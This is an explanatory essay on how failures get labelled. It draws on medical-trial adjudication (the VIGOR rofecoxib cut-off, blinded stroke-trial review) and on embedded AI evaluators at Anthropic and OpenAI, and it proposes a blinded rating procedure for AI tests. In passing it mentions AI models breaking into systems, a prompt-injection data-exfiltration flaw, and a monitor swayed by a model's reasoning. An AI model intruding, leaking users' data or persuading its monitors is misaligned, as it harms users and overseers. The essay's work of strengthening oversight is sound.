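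A milder label can hide harm even when every event stays in the data. If researchers record suicidal behaviour in depressed teenagers as unstable mood, a doctor who looks up suicidal behaviour will find too few cases, and will hardly be surprised to read that depressed teenagers had unstable moods. In an AI test, a reviewer could hide a break-in the same way by recording it as "unexpected tool use".

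The researchers could correct the labels only because they had the forms, which they had for just 34% of the 275 participants. Other events may still be in the wrong category. Even an independent expert could not have found the mistakes by rereading the published tables.

### A cut-off date that favoured the drug

In the VIGOR trial, Merck compared its new painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) with an older drug, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Rofecoxib cut serious damage to the stomach and gut by about half, but more patients had heart attacks on it than on naproxen. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* notes that the investigators suggested naproxen had protected the heart, but that the trial could not establish this because it had no placebo group.

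The published article counted 17 heart attacks on rofecoxib and four on naproxen. It left out heart attacks in three more patients on rofecoxib, and in 2005 the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* publicly criticised the omission. The authors replied that the three had happened after a prespecified cut-off date. Including them would have raised the risk on rofecoxib from about 4.3 times the risk on naproxen to five times, since the two groups were almost the same size.

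The defence of the cut-off date is partly right. Researchers have to stop counting at some point, and those who extend the deadline for an interesting event are also choosing their data. The cut-off for heart attacks was the same for both drugs, so it gave neither an obvious advantage. But the cut-off for stomach and gut problems was a month later. The researchers therefore counted rofecoxib's main benefit for a month longer than its most serious harm, and the article did not tell readers this.

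The cut-off passes the check on timing but fails the checks on equal treatment and visibility. An AI developer could make the same mistake even with a properly dated plan, for instance by counting a model's completed tasks over a whole run but its safety failures only in the first 50 steps.

The length of follow-up also mattered for celecoxib, a similar painkiller. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes an article that reported fewer ulcers after six months, although its authors already had 12-month results showing no advantage. The review also describes a 2002 analysis of VIGOR that added unpublished FDA data and found significantly more serious clotting events, such as heart attacks, on rofecoxib.

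### How blinded adjudication works

Many trials give the final decision about an event to *adjudicators*, experts who do not know which treatment the patient received. Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery (2022), in *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, describe the usual process:

1. A doctor at the hospital assesses the patient and records, for example, a stroke.
2. The hospital sends the evidence, such as brain scans or video footage, to a central team.
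3. The team assesses the evidence in a consistent way, without knowing the treatment.
4. The team's label usually replaces the doctor's in the analysis, though some trials combine the two.

Some trials send the review team only the events that hospitals reported, some add a selection of other cases, and some send every patient's case. Reviewing only reported events is the cheapest option, but it repeats the flaw of rechecking only bad results.

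In three stroke trials, adjudication slightly reduced the number of events. The reduction was similar in both treatment groups, so the comparison between them barely changed. In a test of a single AI model, the same reduction in counted failures would make the model look safer.

### Whether adjudication changes the results

On average, adjudication makes almost no difference to a trial's estimated treatment effect. Godolphin and colleagues cite a review that compared the effect under adjudicators' labels with the effect under local doctors' labels in 47 trials. The ratio was 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.04. Their own analysis of 14 stroke trials gave a ratio of 1.02, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.10. In nine trials, the total cost of adjudication ranged from about £2,700 to £136,000, and each corrected outcome cost about £2,300 on average.

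A developer could reasonably conclude that adjudication is a waste of time for clear-cut failures. The evidence is less reassuring for labels that require more judgement. Researchers often measure agreement between assessors with a statistic called kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When doctors and adjudicators in two trials classified causes of death, they agreed in 88% and 92% of cases, with kappas of 0.79 and 0.83. In another trial they had to judge how likely it was that the treatment had caused a serious adverse event. They agreed only 54% of the time, and kappa was 0.31 even with partial credit for near misses.

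Deciding whether a user, a faulty harness or the model caused a failure is much more like the last of these tasks. AI testers should therefore expect much honest disagreement about causes, and a system card that gives a single confident label probably leaves some of it out.

Bias in one direction is also much more damaging than random error. In simulations described by Godolphin and colleagues, assessors who knew the treatment and favoured one side could change a trial's result by mislabelling about 2% to 6% of participants. Random errors changed the result of one simulated trial of 5,000 patients only when 65% of events were mislabelled. A developer's own reviewers are closer to the biased assessors, because they know whose model they are judging. In the registered office test, relabelling four of 500 runs, or 0.8%, would have been enough to allow the release.

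These are simulations, and Godolphin and colleagues stress that nobody has found a real stroke trial in which such bias changed the conclusion. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* compared local investigators with central reviewers in trials where people knew who was getting which drug. The two differed slightly on how well treatment delayed the cancer's progression, but not on how often tumours shrank. Only about half of the reports that mentioned both assessments published both results, so we don't know how much the assessments differed in the rest.

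Outside experts are not always better judges. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* recommends central assessors only if they make fewer mistakes than on-site assessors, and says researchers often don't know whether they do. An engineer who built a test environment may recognise a server fault that an outsider would mistake for sabotage. Outside raters therefore need the engineer's account of the fault, without the engineer's opinion on how to label it.

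### A report that Anthropic closed and then accepted

On October 25, 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger told Anthropic about a flaw that could leak Claude users' private data. He reported it through HackerOne, a service that handles such reports for companies. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*, the report was closed on the grounds that it concerned model safety rather than a security vulnerability. After Rehberger published his findings, Anthropic told him that the flaw was in scope.

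The first label was understandable, because an attacker had to manipulate the model, and companies often handle such manipulation separately from ordinary software bugs. But a user whose data has leaked would surely call it a security problem. A report can concern both model manipulation and a security problem, just as a failure can be both misuse and misalignment.

Anthropic's documentation already warned about risks of this kind, so the company was not hiding the danger. Whoever closed the report may simply have made a mistake. Still, the flaw was the same before and after publication. Rehberger was well placed to contest the label because he had studied a public product and could publish his findings. Someone working inside the company would see far more evidence but might need permission to discuss it.

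### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" and set conditions for evaluators' independence, including that they hold no equity in the company. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

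The table compares the METR arrangement at Anthropic with two of OpenAI's four pilots. Its details come mainly from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
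|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Training, evaluations and internal use of models, within agreed limits | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Public reports, including the limits on the work | Transluce controls the text but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
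| Redactions | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can remove confidential information | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |

OpenAI's agreements with METR and Goodfire follow the same general pattern, with an agreed scope, independent publication and redaction of confidential information. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

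OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilots fall short of Altman's promise.

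Staff do not always write down why they chose a label, so checking a classification can depend on talking to them. Under the OpenAI pilot, if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who thinks a failure was mislabelled may therefore hesitate to tell Apollo.

### Whether outsiders can contest a label

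Evaluators can publicly contest a developer's classification even when both agree that the immediate danger is small, as METR has done with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published three weeks after the October announcement, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but considered it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold".

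METR's criticism can also lead to corrections. After reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR published an updated review alongside the original, with an appendix explaining the differences, so readers could see both the initial disagreement and its outcome. METR expected Anthropic to make corresponding changes to the public report.

The right to disagree is less useful if readers cannot see the evidence. In its assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative to avoid helping competitors, which is a legitimate concern. METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. That is much better than an unexplained gap, but outsiders still have to take part of the argument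 on trust.

The amount of redaction also varies between exercises. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted in the text.

Transluce comes closest to reviewing individual labels, because its staff will examine OpenAI's alignment evaluations and transcripts of earlier runs. It can also report which access requests OpenAI declined. However, the ban on publishing results about internal-only models could cover the failures outsiders most need to know about, such as the Hugging Face break-in. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee could at least question a label in private.

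Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix findings before assessors publish them. This makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but the case for delay is much weaker for a dispute over how a failure was classified, which usually gives attackers nothing to use.

None of the published terms lets evaluators set a classification or make a developer change one. Evaluators can try to persuade the company, complain to its executives or board, and publish what their agreement allows. This is better than relying on the developer's word, but a system card can still include only the developer's classification.

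### A workable procedure for AI tests

Developers could adapt medical adjudication without giving up control of their products. They would need it only for labels that require judgement, since a script can go on counting opened files. A procedure might work as follows:

1. Before the test, the developer and an outside evaluator write a rule for each label, with examples. Raters may choose more than one cause, or "cannot tell".
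2. After the test, someone who will not rate the runs mixes every flagged run with a random sample of passes. This person removes the model's name, the grader's verdict and any sign of the label the developer prefers.
3. Two raters, at least one of them from outside the company, label every run separately. They first see only the actions and results, and then the model's written reasoning.
4. The raters discuss their disagreements. The system card gives their original labels as well as the final ones, and lists the cases on which they still disagree.

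Raters should see a model's actions before its reasoning because the reasoning can be persuasive, as it was for the Anthropic monitor that read Mythos 5's transcript. If the reasoning changes a rater's mind, the rater should record why.

Suppose a script flags 18 of 500 runs, and the raters read those 18 and a random 100 of the other 482. They agree that 13 of the flagged runs are failures and two are not, and they disagree about three. They also find one failure among the 100 passes. If *F* is the number of confirmed failures among the flagged runs, *P* the number of unflagged runs, *n* the number of those that the raters read, and *k* the number of failures they find there, then

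estimated failures = *F* + (*k*/*n*) × *P*.

This gives 13 + (1/100) × 482, or about 18 failures, and about 21 if all three disputed runs also count. The failure rate is therefore between 3.6% and 4.2%. Reviewing only the flagged runs would have given a rate between 2.6% and 3.2%.

The estimate is still rough because one failure in a sample of 100 is compatible with anything from almost no missed failures to about 26 in the 482 unflagged runs. A release decision that depended on the result would need a larger sample. The system card should also report agreement on the flagged runs separately, because the raters agreed on 115 of the 118 runs they read (97%) but on only 15 of the 18 that the script had flagged (83%).

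If reading each run takes 15 minutes, each rater needs about 30 hours. Long agent runs would take much longer, and raters would need suitable clearance to read transcripts about weapons. Embedded evaluators are obvious candidates, because developers have already screened them and given some of them access to transcripts.

Raters may recognise a model from its style, so the blinding won't be perfect. They also cannot resolve every question by reading transcripts. Anthropic changed its verdict on the 2026 intrusions only after rerunning the models, and two people with the original transcripts might reasonably have answered "cannot tell". When raters cannot tell, the run should still count as a failure, with its cause unknown.

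The developer should be free to publish its own label and reasons beside the raters', since it may know something they missed. The developer and the raters should use the same written rule. The outside evaluator should help write that rule, because even the most careful adjudicators would have left out the same three heart attacks if they had applied VIGOR's cut-off date.
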